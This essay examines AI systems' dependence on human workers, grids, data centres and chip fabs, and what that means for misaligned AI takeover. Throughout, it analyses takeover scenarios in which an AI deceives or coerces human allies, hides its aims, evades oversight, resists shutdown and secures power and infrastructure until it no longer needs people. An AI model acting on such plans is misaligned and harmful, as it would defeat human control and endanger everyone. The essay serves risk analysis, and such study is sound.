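# AI's dependence on human labor and robots, and what it means for AI takeover

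## What AI systems need from people, and why it bears on takeover

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on equipment that people build, power and repair. Researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI worry above all about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would reject. They fear a takeover, in which AI systems gain control that people cannot reverse. But an AI would stop running if the power stations stopped, so until it could do without people, it might have to wait for capable robots or keep people alive and working.

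A chatbot such as Claude or ChatGPT runs in a data center, a building full of servers with specialized processors called GPUs, where technicians replace failed parts and maintain the cooling. Questions and answers travel over fiber-optic cables, which workers replace when needed. Human operators run the power plants that supply the grid. GPUs last about five to seven years, according to Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts, and new ones come from chip factories (fabs) such as those of the Taiwanese company TSMC. Engineers there know which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong without them. The fabs need lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto thin discs of silicon, and the silicon industry needs high-purity quartz, which miners dig from a few specialized mines and drivers transport. All of this, from the data center back to the mine, is the AI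 production stack.

Nobody has counted the people needed to sustain today's AI systems. Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR comes closest to a figure in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a published conversation with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, where she guesses tens of millions. Lee expects the number to be large because the work has to be done in many different places. If AI systems need a material from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do the part of the job that machines cannot.

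### Self-sufficient AI

This dependence would end once AI became self-sufficient. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), a post in Cotra's newsletter Planned Obsolescence, defines self-sufficient AI as a set of AI systems, plus the machines that sustain them, that could keep running and making more copies indefinitely if every human died. The machines include the chips, the industry that makes and powers the chips, and the robots that would build and maintain that industry.

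This is a demanding standard. Just to keep running, the AI systems would have to repair and eventually replace everything they run on. To multiply, they could at first rewrite their code to fit more copies on the same hardware, but these gains would run out, and then they would need new quartz, wafers, buildings and power plants. Over longer periods, they would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with the heat and pollution from their factories, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra says today's systems cannot do this. She expects self-sufficiency within about ten years, and Lee expects it much later.

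Her definition depends on deployment as well as capability. Suppose an AI model could run a power plant through robots, but people still run the plants because nobody has handed the job over. If everyone died that week, the AI might fail because it lacked robots in the right places, though Cotra allows that it might find some clever way out. Testing a model on its own therefore can't show whether AI is self-sufficient; someone would have to look at the power plants and fabs. Cotra counts this in the definition's favor, because she expects companies to automate their own production as soon as the technology allows, and anyone who thinks they will be slow has a substantive disagreement with her about the future. She also expects a period in which robots do most of the work, a few people still do odd tasks along the chain, and nobody is sure whether those people are replaceable.

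### The dependence argument

Cotra's interest in the milestone comes from its link to extinction: AI systems that killed every last person before reaching it would be destroying themselves too. Heninger built a whole argument on this thought in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, where TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society. His target was a picture from Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), an influential essay on why advanced AI would probably kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote there that losing a conflict with a powerful enough AI looks at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead "within the same second." Heninger's reply was that people could lose such a conflict without the AI winning it. As premises, the argument runs like this:

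1. The AI has long-term goals, which it will go on pursuing for years or centuries.
2. It can pursue them only while it has working hardware to run on.
3. People keep that hardware working, and nothing else can yet do their jobs.
4. So an AI that killed everyone now would defeat its own goals.

The conclusion is about order and timing, and it gives an AI no reason to spare anyone once the third premise stops being true. One reader of the AI Impacts post agreed that a power-seeking AI would need people for more than zero days, but complained that the post did little to establish how many more, because Heninger had not tried to solve the problem from the AI's side.

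It is also unclear whether Heninger's argument applies to the scenario it targets. Another reader pointed out that an AI able to kill everyone in one second would presumably have secured its independence first, and Yudkowsky's essay does assume this. In a passage that appears in *One does not simply replace the humans*, a separate statement of the dependence argument, the AI quickly reaches "overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure" by using molecular machinery that it orders from laboratories over the internet. If this is possible, premise 3 can fail quickly and without any robots. Whether Yudkowsky's full scenario is plausible therefore depends on the technology, and Heninger's argument doesn't settle that. The argument does count against the looser version that people often take from the essay, in which the AI attacks while it still relies on the present economy and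 somehow keeps running.

Heninger himself considered four objections, one of which is that the AI could work out the necessary skills unaided. He accepts that it might, but replies that it couldn't be confident of this until it had tried. It would be risking its whole future on untested ability in many trades, any of which could turn out to be indispensable. Robots with hands as good as human hands would reduce the risk but not remove it, since most people have such hands and still find particular skills hard to learn. This reply is persuasive if the AI must master everything at the outset, but it might not have to. A reader suggested that enough automated industry might give the AI years to learn repair and expansion, and salvaged parts could extend that time. The AI would then be gambling only on the skills it needed in the first few years.

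Heninger argues that people would notice if an AI practiced supporting itself before a takeover, because it is much easier to find out whether an AI is manufacturing semiconductors or maintaining its own grid than whether it is lying about its goals. This seems to be the weakest of his four answers, because it assumes the AI would practice in secret. Cotra expects companies to do the automating themselves, openly and for profit. In the scenario of *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a hidden coalition of AI systems persuades a laboratory to let it build helpful robots and drones, and the public approves because the results are profitable and impressive. The post argues that killing people would be easy by that stage, and that the hard part would be automating the economy, which the coalition needs to keep running without human workers. Inspectors could watch every step of such a rollout without learning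 anything about the intentions behind it. The AI would not have to own the robots from the start, either. Policy analysts at RAND, an American research organization, warn that millions of robots in ordinary use may be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI.

A third objection is that the AI could enslave or persuade the people who have the skills it needs, until it acquires those skills itself. Heninger answers that it would need all of the relevant people, across many countries and political loyalties, which is much harder than winning over a chosen few. This answer holds if they must all join a conspiracy, but it holds less well if the AI simply leaves the economy running. A turbine engineer already works for wages without knowing which programs the electricity runs. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes AI systems without bodies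 that recruit a limited number of human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later, and have them rent servers and buy property. Only those allies would need persuading, and everyone else could carry on as before, at least until the AI's aims became obvious.

The last objection is that the AI might not care whether it survives. Heninger concedes that the argument would then be irrelevant, but he notes that much of the case for fearing AI would also fail. That case rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different long-term goals will all seek resources and self-preservation as means to them. An AI with no long-term goals has less reason to seize the world. Heninger also concedes that some people kill others and then themselves, and that an AI could do the equivalent. One reader described a more mundane version, in which a successor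 to ChaosGPT, a 2023 chatbot agent that its maker told to destroy humanity, plays the part of a villain without thinking through the consequences. It gains control of enough computing and power to do terrible harm, and later, when it needs maintenance, it tries to reach the right people and gets no answer. The dependence argument doesn't rule out this case, because it assumes that the AI plans competently.

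*One does not simply replace the humans* draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same premises. It argues that even an AI that intended to break with humanity would do best by cooperating, because people are the best physical workforce available. Commenters agreed that an AI would cooperate but did not find this reassuring. One wrote that a hostile AI would cooperate too, while checking at every step whether it had become self-sufficient enough to stop. Another noted that people could be disempowered for a while before dying. On this reading, AI's need for people gives humanity time, and the value of that time depends on whether anyone uses it to discover the AI's goals.

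### RAND's study of extinction

Researchers at RAND asked whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Vermeer, 2025), published in Scientific American, describes their work. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, and his colleagues Lathrop and Moon tried to disprove the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They set aside whether an AI would want to kill everyone, and counted only the death of the entire species, because a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. They then examined three means of killing.

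Nine countries hold somewhat more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. The team judged that firing all of them would be catastrophic but that some people would most likely survive, because humanity is too widely scattered and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland. Engineered disease could come closer to killing everyone. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of those it reached would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, but a combination of pathogens might approach total lethality. The hard part would then be finding the communities that had cut themselves off. The third means was deliberately heating the planet. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic that people make in a year, would leave nowhere habitable.

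From these cases the team drew four things that an AI would need:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to carry on without people to support it.

They concluded that the attempt would fail without all four. The underlying report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, describes the last as the ability to "survive and operate without human maintainers," as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). In the disease scenario, for example, the pandemic would kill maintenance workers too, and the infrastructure that AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" while isolated groups of people were still alive.

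RAND's argument is in one respect stronger than Heninger's, because it applies even to an AI that does not mind dying. In Heninger's argument, the AI holds back because it values its future, whereas RAND's AI fails because it stops working before the job is finished.

The need to survive without human maintainers does not apply equally to every extinction scenario. The report leaves it out of the minimum capabilities for heating the planet, listing only large-scale chemical production, concealment and intent. This is probably because gases that persist for centuries would keep warming the Earth whether or not any computer was running. An AI with no wish to outlive humanity could use human workers to make the gases and would not need to keep running after people died. The report calls this scenario a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of the team's hypothesis, but says it is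 unclear what AI would contribute to it. The team could neither establish a likely extinction risk from disease nor rule one out.

The Existential Risk Observatory replied that an advanced AI would not be limited to three methods that people had already thought of. Its main objection, though, was that an AI could take control while killing relatively few people, then cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time. Those who seize power seldom kill the population they want to rule. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one death for every 8,000 inhabitants.

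The reply is right that RAND tested the harder of two tasks. An AI that must kill everyone while people are still free to resist needs all four capabilities at once. An AI already in control could let people go on running the power plants while it built, or had them build, the machines to replace them, so it could acquire the fourth capability after takeover. The reply therefore shows that an AI could postpone independence from human labor, but it doesn't explain how the AI would get people to obey. In the Dutch example, Germany had an army on the ground. An AI would need something to play that part, whether soldiers who obeyed it, armed drones or a threat grave enough to work from a distance.

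### Running, growing and holding power

Takeover and extinction are separate events, and the dependence argument does not apply equally to both. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power. Greenblatt guesses that about half of those alive would die in expectation, and that the chance of literal extinction would be around 25 percent. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, so the breakdown is more useful than the totals. Most of the extinction risk, about 15 percentage points, comes from industrial expansion after the takeover, when AI-run factories and power plants would spread until they destroyed the conditions that people live in. He puts the chance that the takeover itself would kill everyone at only about 5 percent. The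 dependence argument is strongest against extinction during the takeover. It does not apply to extinction from later industrial expansion, because by then the AI would have its own industry.

In the expansion Greenblatt describes, people would die as a by-product, which also conflicts with RAND's requirement that the AI have extinction as its objective. *But why would the AI kill us?* goes further, arguing that an AI truly indifferent to life would eventually destroy all of it. Greenblatt is less sure, because keeping people alive would take very little of the AI's resources, and even a slight preference for doing so might be enough for it to spare them.

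An AI's need for human workers does not protect everyone during a takeover. Greenblatt mentions that killing fewer people could help an AI keep human allies for a transitional period. He also thinks that weaker AIs would have more reason to kill on a large scale, because they would otherwise find it harder to secure power. Yet weaker AIs are also the most likely to depend on human workers. Such an AI has reason to spare the people whose work it needs and to attack those who could stop it, and these are often different people.

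Much of the confusion in this debate comes from failing to separate what an AI needs to keep running, to grow and to hold power. To keep running, it needs electricity, cooling and repairs for existing hardware. A stock of working GPUs might last for years if the power stayed on. To grow, it needs much more, including mines, fabs and construction, apart from whatever it can gain by making its own software more efficient. To hold power, it needs to prevent people from taking control back, through force, persuasion or secrecy. It could in principle do this while people did all the work of maintaining and expanding its hardware. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control while still relying on people for key physical tasks. Karnofsky's definition of defeat, in which people end up "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained," also allows for this, since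 only the first of those outcomes removes the workforce.

Accounts of how people might lose control of AI therefore say little about mines and chip factories. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgment that today's systems cannot cause such a loss. To do so, according to the article, they would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. An AI could improve at all of these without being able to replace an electrical transformer.

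Workers whom an AI cannot replace keep some leverage over it, because they could stop work. Their leverage depends on how many of them there are and how quickly the machines would fail without them. Cotra argues that it matters a great deal whether an AI needs a million people or a thousand, because once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group, coerced or willing, could provide all the human help it needs.

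## Data centers and power grids without staff

Workers' leverage over an AI depends partly on unattended endurance, which is how long a facility keeps running after its staff stop coming. Suppose nobody comes to work at a large AI data center or at the power plants and control rooms that supply it, but the equipment is intact and nobody attacks it. Many of the chips could keep working for years, but the electricity would probably fail within a few days unless something took over the operators' work.

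### Inside the data center

A server can run without anyone touching it. Besides the technicians who replace failed parts, a data center has facility engineers who maintain the equipment all the servers share, such as transformers, backup generators, and the pumps and chillers that remove heat. Their absence would make little difference for the first few hours. After that, the shared equipment matters most, because a broken server reduces the data center's capacity only slightly, while a broken pump can stop a whole hall.

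If the grid fails, batteries carry the load for a few minutes while diesel generators start, and the generators then run until their tanks are empty. According to National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013), which argues for small local grids, emergency generators have a 40 percent failure rate and usually have to run for only 24 hours or less. With nobody to refill the tanks and check the oil, most would stop within one or two days. An AI data center probably stores more fuel and tests its generators more often than the hospitals and military bases the article discusses, but it still needs tanker drivers to deliver fuel.

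Cooling is a second shared dependence, because nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat. In many AI data centers, pumps push liquid through metal plates on the chips and out to chillers or cooling towers. If the pumps stop, the chips slow down and then switch themselves off within minutes. Cooling towers work by evaporating water. Each kilogram that evaporates removes about 2.4 megajoules of heat, so a 100-megawatt data center that shed all its heat this way would need about 3,600 tonnes of water a day, or about one and a half Olympic swimming pools.

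That water often comes from a public supply whose pumps run on grid power. Alexandra von Meier, an electricity researcher, told National Geographic that losing tap water is the most immediately life-threatening effect of a widespread blackout. The loss would also stop a data center that relies on evaporation for cooling. Dry coolers, which work like a car radiator, avoid this problem but use more electricity. Even with enough power and water, filters clog and pumps leak, so cooling would probably get worse over months.

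### How fast the chips fail

The best records of chip failure come from training runs, in which thousands of chips work together for weeks to produce a model. Meta reported in 2024 that training its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. The infrastructure company Lablup monitored a much smaller cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs in late 2025, and its paper *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failure events in 55 days. Meta's rate was about 17 interruptions a year per 100 chips, close to Lablup's rate of about 22 failure events.

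Most of these events may not have been dead chips. Ten of Lablup's 17 events produced a fault code from the GPU, and the recommended response to every one of those codes is to restart a program, reset the GPU or reboot the server, all of which software can do with nobody in the room. Lablup's system automatically retried halted jobs, typically after 11 minutes, but only four of its 12 series of retries got the job running again. Some servers kept causing trouble, and three of the 63 accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job.

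Other failures need physical repair. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's report of hardware failures of 2 to 5 percent a month in its AI clusters, many of which the vendor had to repair. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) cites a system of 16,000 older GPUs in which the failure rate varied sevenfold. Published rates come from machines that people maintain, and an abandoned data center could do considerably worse. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) reports that tracking down recurring faults cut the daily failure rate on a cluster of thousands of GPUs from 2 percent to 0.1 percent, and that engineers also removed weak machines before large runs.

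An illustrative calculation shows what a given rate would mean. Suppose a data center has 16,000 chips and each has a constant 10 percent annual rate of permanent failure, independent of the others. About 1,600 chips would fail in a year at the starting rate. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so that is one failure every five and a half hours. The number still working after *t* years is:

16,000 × e^(−0.1*t*)

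At this rate, about 61 percent of the chips, or 9,700, would still work after five years, and half would be lost after about seven. The result depends heavily on the failure rate. If 2 percent of the chips failed permanently each month, about 30 percent would survive five years. At 5 percent a month, about one in twenty would.

A training run would stop much sooner than these figures suggest. The chips share one calculation and exchange results at every step, so a single failure can halt them all and a single slow machine can delay them all. *MCCL* (2026) estimates that in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the first failure would probably come within half an hour even if each network link lasted five years on average. Engineers deal with failures by saving the run's progress at intervals and restarting on spare machines. Lablup's cluster had 60 servers for training and three spares, with eight GPUs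 in each. If 10 percent of its 504 GPUs failed permanently each year, one would fail about every week. If each failure put a whole server out of use, the spares would run out in about three weeks, and a week later there would be too few servers for the original job.

An AI might rewrite a job to run on fewer chips, since that is software work. But large clusters need spare capacity even when failed hardware is being repaired. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) used two and a half years of GPU error data from a large research system to estimate that bigger systems would need 5 to 20 percent spare capacity to absorb failures. Without repairs, that spare capacity would keep shrinking as hardware failed.

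A service that answers queries tolerates chip failures better. It runs many copies of a model, each on a small group of chips, so a failure interrupts only one copy. Its capacity still may not match the share of chips that survive. In the illustrative case, if every copy needed all eight chips in its server, only about 2 percent of the servers would be complete after five years. If a copy could run on any four of the eight, about 84 percent of the servers could still host one. Capacity therefore declines slowly only if the software can use partly broken servers. Engineers already work on related problems, and *ReviveMoE* covers how to recover such services quickly when the failed hardware may not come back soon.

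None of this accounts for a shared fault, such as a failed cooling pump, that stops thousands of chips at once. But if power and cooling kept working, an AI could go years before it needed replacement chips from a working factory.

### Power plants without operators

No one has tested how long a country's power grid would run without staff, so the most direct estimates come from the question-and-answer column The Straight Dope. *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails* answers a reader who asked how long his electricity would last after a zombie outbreak. SDStaff Una, a power-plant engineer, drew on months spent in control rooms and on conversations with plant operators. The answer uses data from the early 2000s, when coal supplied half of US electricity. It considers two cases, one in which the staff vanish within hours and one in which some remain and have time to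 prepare.

| Type of plant | Staff vanish within hours | Some staff remain and have warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gas | About one to three days | Little or no fuel on site, so the plant depends on people who keep the wells and pipelines working |
| Coal | Many plants stop within 12 to 18 hours | 45 to 60 days of coal, or six months or more at reduced output |
| Nuclear | Perhaps a few days to a week | Perhaps a year or more, until refueling |
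| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Until an essential part fails |

Gas plants burn fuel in a turbine much like a jet engine, and computers handle most of the control. SDStaff Una once worked at a plant that ran almost unattended for three days at a time, with operators only lowering its output at night and raising it in the morning. Plants that also use the exhaust heat to make steam have more moving parts and need more attention. The main weakness of gas plants is their fuel supply, because people have to maintain the pressure in the pipelines that deliver the gas. Some pipeline controls and equipment run on electricity, so a blackout can cut off the gas, and losing the gas can then spread the blackout.

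Coal plants need people from hour to hour. Workers in bulldozers push coal from an outdoor pile onto a conveyor, which fills bunkers above the burners. Full bunkers hold between eight hours' supply and a little over a day's, but output can start to fall after two to four hours. Operators also have to answer a critical alarm every one to three hours on average, for problems such as ash that needs flushing or steam that is too hot. A plant could therefore stop on its first day without staff, even with two months of coal in its yard.

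Nuclear plants typically go about 500 days between refuelings, so lack of fuel would not be the first thing to stop them. The two operators the engineer consulted still expected an unattended plant to last no more than about a week, and less if something required an operator to respond. For safety, protective systems shut down a reactor when a reading leaves its permitted range, and they don't restart it, so an unattended plant is likely to stop. The fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so cooling pumps must keep running, normally on power from the grid or from diesel generators.

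Hydroelectric plants have few controls, the water behind a dam can last for weeks or months, and operators can run some plants remotely. Water Power Magazine's *Beyond automation increasing plant efficiency* describes a study in which a remote center with ten operators would let plants cut their own operating staff from five to two, or to none. Plants with no operating staff would still have people on site, because the plan relied on maintenance workers who had learned to operate the plant locally. Dams can also run short-handed. In May 2025, after federal job cuts, the Grand Coulee Dam in Washington State had about 70 percent of the staff it needed, Jefferson Public Radio (2025) reported. Missed maintenance probably leads to wear that appears later.

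Wind and solar farms need no fuel, and computers run them most of the time. A wind turbine stops itself when it detects a fault, and some faults need a technician, so an abandoned wind farm would lose its turbines one by one. Solar panels have almost no moving parts, but most of the inverters that connect them to the grid follow the grid's alternating current and switch off when it disappears, partly to protect repair crews. A solar farm could therefore stop supplying power in full sunshine if the rest of the grid failed.

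### What an AI could do from the control room

The estimates for vanished staff assume that nobody operates the controls. An AI might be able to operate them without a body, because much of an operator's work is reading screens and issuing commands. That depends on how each plant connects its controls. The US power industry had to look into this in 2020, when it planned for operators falling ill with COVID-19.

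*Assessing and Mitigating the Novel Coronavirus (COVID-19)* notes "the limited ability of generating facilities to be operated remotely." This planning guide comes from the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, through which power companies coordinate with the government, and it describes incidents at two plants. At one, an operator felt ill, and a colleague ran the unit from a separate engineering workstation while cleaners disinfected the control room. At the other, an operator tested positive and two crewmates had to isolate. Managers shut that unit down because its engineering workstation could monitor the plant but could not safely control it while it was running. An AI that broke into the second plant's workstation could have watched the unit but not run it safely.

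The pandemic plans also indicate how far staffing can fall, though none of them tried to run plants with no staff at all. The ESCC guide considers a nine-month pandemic in which plants lose 40 percent of their workforce and get no help from other companies. It puts control room operators, their technicians and shift supervisors in the top tier of essential staff because training their replacements takes so long. According to EPRI, the Electric Power Research Institute, earlier emergency plans typically called for housing staff in isolation once a plant had lost 40 percent of its control room operators or 20 percent of the technicians who maintain instruments and controls. Some plants kept part of their maintenance staff on call at home. Power Magazine reported that US regulators considered relaxing limits on working hours at nuclear plants so that the remaining staff could cover more shifts.

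### Why a grid can fail while its plants still work

A power grid stores very little energy, so at every moment its plants have to produce about as much as customers use. Most large generators spin in step with one another. They slow down when customers draw more power than the plants supply and speed up when customers draw less, and the frequency of the current falls or rises with their speed. Automatic controls correct small differences within seconds by adjusting the flow of fuel, steam or water. These controls have a limited range, and operators have to bring in other plants before it is used up. When frequency or voltage drifts too far, protective devices disconnect plants and lines to prevent damage, and each disconnection can make the imbalance worse.

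In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas raised demand for heating while the cold disabled power plants and the equipment that served them. *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* (Crump, 2022) recounts that the state couldn't generate enough electricity, so operators had to cut customers off to reduce demand.

Too little demand also causes problems. During New York's 2020 lockdown, peak demand fell to around 15,000 megawatts. With demand that low and plants still generating, the voltage could spike, and operators had to hold it within safe limits, according to *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026) by NYISO, which runs New York's grid. EPRI found that worldwide demand was typically about 10 percent below normal during the pandemic. Demand would change far more if most people stopped working or died. A large data center could add to the problem if it switched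 to its own generators after a disturbance, because its whole load would leave the grid at once.

Very few people do this balancing. At NYISO, seven people at a time kept power flowing to nearly 20 million New Yorkers, according to Daily Energy Insider's *In isolation, NYISO volunteers work to keep power running*. Operators need months of training on software that shows tens of thousands of data points, refreshed every six seconds, a NYISO manager said in Greentech Media's *New York’s Coronavirus Threat Pushes Grid Operators to Work and Live*. To protect operators from COVID-19, NYISO had 31 of them live at its two control centers for about eight weeks, along with six managers and support staff. PJM, which runs a neighboring grid, isolated its operators for a month, according to IEEE-USA InSight's *PES report ensuring service continuity during the pandemic*. According to industry guidance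 in Electricity Forum's *Power sector COVID19 strategy*, losing more than a third of one organization's shift supervisors could compromise operations.

An AI with the same data and controls could plausibly do much of this work, because the work is mostly spotting patterns and planning for the next fault, though the AI could not clear a fallen tree from a line. Without operators of any kind, nobody would correct a growing imbalance on the grid. SDStaff Una expected scattered blackouts within four to six hours, an unstable system within 12, and most of the United States and Canada without power within 24, apart from rare pockets near hydroelectric plants.

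The blackout of August 2003 suggests that a fast collapse is realistic. A fairly minor series of events took more than 265 power plants offline within a few hours, even though the control rooms were staffed. Operators separated an area of western New York with nearly 6,000 megawatts of supply and later used it to restart the rest. An unattended grid would have nobody to do either, so it would probably stay down after a collapse. Large plants generally need outside power to start up, and crews have to reconnect customers in small blocks to keep supply and demand matched. Restarting is harder still because the grid and communications networks depend on each other, as *The consequences of large scale blackouts* points out.

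### Days, weeks or years

In an online debate about AI takeover, one commenter who argued that AI depends on human labor wrote that the electricity would fail soon after an AI killed everyone. Another replied that nuclear and hydroelectric plants could run by themselves for weeks or months, and solar panels and radioisotope generators indefinitely. The first explained that "soon" had meant days or weeks, but accepted that months seemed plausible.

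That concession looks too generous for the grid as a whole. Engineering evidence suggests that the grid would fail within days, and perhaps within one day, if neither people nor machines did the operators' work. This evidence is thin, because it relies heavily on one engineer's judgment and on an older mix of plants. Coal plants would be among the first to stop, and coal now supplies a much smaller share of US electricity, but gas has replaced much of it and might last only a day or two longer. A large fleet of batteries could also steady the grid for some hours.

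The second commenter's claims about individual power sources were better supported. A hydroelectric plant might well run for weeks if it could separate from the failing grid and still had customers for its power. The claim about nuclear plants is weaker, since the operators SDStaff Una consulted gave estimates in days. Radioisotope generators last for decades, but a typical one produces a few hundred watts at most, less than a single modern AI chip can use.

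The same commenter argued more convincingly that a capable AI wouldn't just let the grid crash, because it could deliberately shut down most of the system and keep the parts it wanted. According to SDStaff Una, human operators with enough warning would do much the same. They would cut off whole areas, split the network into islands and disable non-critical alarms that might stop a plant. An AI with access to the right switches might keep one dam supplying one data center until something broke that needed physical repair. The commenter also pointed to Amazon's data center beside a nuclear plant and asked why an AI there would care about the rest of the grid. It would have to at first, because the reactor needs operators and normally relies on the grid for backup power.

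Solar panels with batteries avoid most of these problems. In a separate exchange, another skeptic claimed that an AI would run out of power within two weeks, but conceded the point after learning that the AI had its own solar supply. A small system is easy to build. A server with eight GPUs draws roughly 10 kilowatts. If panels in a sunny place average a quarter of their rated output, the server needs about 40 kilowatts of panels, as much as half a dozen houses might have on their roofs, and about 160 kilowatt-hours of batteries to get through 16 hours without sun. A 100-megawatt data center needs 10,000 times as much, or 400 megawatts of panels covering roughly eight square kilometers and 1,600 megawatt-hours of batteries. It would need more of both for winter and cloudy weeks.

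A solar system with batteries could run "for days, weeks, or possibly even years" without people, according to a National Geographic article promoting the idea. Dust would gradually reduce the panels' output, and inverters and batteries would wear out, so years seems a fair guess for a well-built system. The difficulty for an AI is getting one built. Many home solar systems shut down in a blackout. An electrician could rewire them with ordinary parts, but an AI would need a robot or a willing person to do it. An AI that planned ahead could have people build the power supply while they were still at work.

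## Chip factories and their suppliers

A data center could run for years without replacement chips, but the factories that make those chips would probably stop within days or weeks of losing their staff. Workers in the newest factories hardly ever touch a wafer, the disc of silicon that carries the chips. Most of them maintain the machines, and a factory can't finish a wafer unless it has at least one working machine of every kind.

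### How a wafer becomes an AI chip

TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI chips. Its suppliers melt purified silicon, pull it into a large single crystal, and slice and polish it into wafers 300 millimeters (12 inches) across. Machines in TSMC's factories then build transistors and wiring on each wafer in layers. For a typical layer, one machine deposits a thin film and another coats it with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the photoresist. Other machines wash away part of the photoresist, etch the film where it is bare, strip off the remaining photoresist and clean the wafer. The cycle repeats for dozens of layers, and an advanced wafer goes through roughly a thousand steps in about three months.

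In a modern fab, these steps normally run without anyone handling the wafers. Sealed carriers hold up to 25 wafers each, and hoists on ceiling rails lower them onto the machines, where a robot arm takes the wafers out. Dispatching software decides which carrier goes where next. Scheduling is harder than on a car assembly line because each wafer returns to the same kinds of machine many times, and wafers at different stages compete for them. In 2025, TSMC made 12,682 different products using 305 technologies. Some steps also have to follow each other within hours, before air or moisture spoils a fresh surface. TSMC has added AI to its dispatching software and is extending the transport system to connect separate areas of its fabs.

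The finished wafer holds processors, but an AI chip also needs fast memory. Memory companies such as SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it by stacking memory chips and connecting them with vertical wires. In a packaging process called CoWoS, machines then mount the processor and several memory stacks side by side on a layer of fine wiring. Packaging plants probably need more manual work than wafer fabs. TSMC was still extending its manufacturing software to its packaging plants in 2025, and had to develop a new carrier so the overhead transport system could handle the plants' varied containers. After packaging, workers in other factories mount the chips on circuit boards and build the servers.

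### The people in an automated fab

Engineers have long expected fabs to run without people. Semiconductor Digest's *The challenges of macro integration for fully automated 300mm fabs*, written around 2000, predicted that fabs for 300-millimeter wafers would become fully automated over time. A roadmap published by SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, divides automation into levels. At the first, fabs install automatic transport and start tracking defects. At the second, software dispatches wafers in real time and adjusts each run based on measurements from earlier runs. At the third, software schedules work in advance and is meant to predict problems. The toolmaker Applied Materials wrote in 2020 that many manufacturers were moving to this third level. These improvements mostly automate moving wafers and controlling machines, and people still have to open the machines to repair them.

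TSMC's own figures show how many people the company still employs:

| Job | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 8,737 | 9,582 | +10% |
| Professionals | 40,477 | 44,690 | +10% |
| Assistant engineers and clerical staff | 10,207 | 11,368 | +11% |
| Technicians | 24,404 | 24,917 | +2% |
| Total | 83,825 | 90,557 | +8% |

The table covers the whole company, including research and sales, so it overstates the number of people who work in fabs. The slow growth in technicians could suggest that automation is taking over routine work, although TSMC may just have hired more researchers. But the number of technicians did not fall, and the company still had one technician for every 1.8 professionals.

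Equipment technicians clean, adjust and repair the machines. Process engineers work out why wafers are defective. *Semiconductor Fabs III*, an online account of fab work, gives the example of transistors that switch on at the wrong voltage. This fault points to the one or two machines that form a particular insulating layer, and the engineers responsible then search those machines' signals and maintenance records for the cause. An AI with access to the data could do much of this diagnosis, but it would still need someone to replace the faulty part.

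People whom TSMC doesn't employ do much of the work. Toolmakers keep their own engineers at customers' fabs. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, earned €8.2 billion from upgrades and maintenance in 2025, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. That is a quarter of its sales. Other crews look after the fab's water, gases, exhaust and power, and construction workers build the next fab. TSMC's program for protecting information also uses more than 1,800 outside security staff.

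Claims about "lights-out" factories, which can supposedly run in the dark because they need no workers, need checking. Wikiwand's *Lights out (manufacturing)* credits the Taiwanese company ASE with 56 such factories, but ASE packages and tests chips that other companies have made. The same article says, without a source, that 300-millimeter wafer production is completely automated, but adds that workers monitor the process and repair faulty machines. Mark da Silva, who leads SEMI's work on smart manufacturing, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Smart Manufacturing Makes Gains In Chip Industry* that a lights-out factory is "not a realistic goal." He prefers to call a factory fully automated if it can run without intervention for a period of time, and an AI that had lost its human workers would need to know how long that period is.

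### What would stop an unstaffed fab

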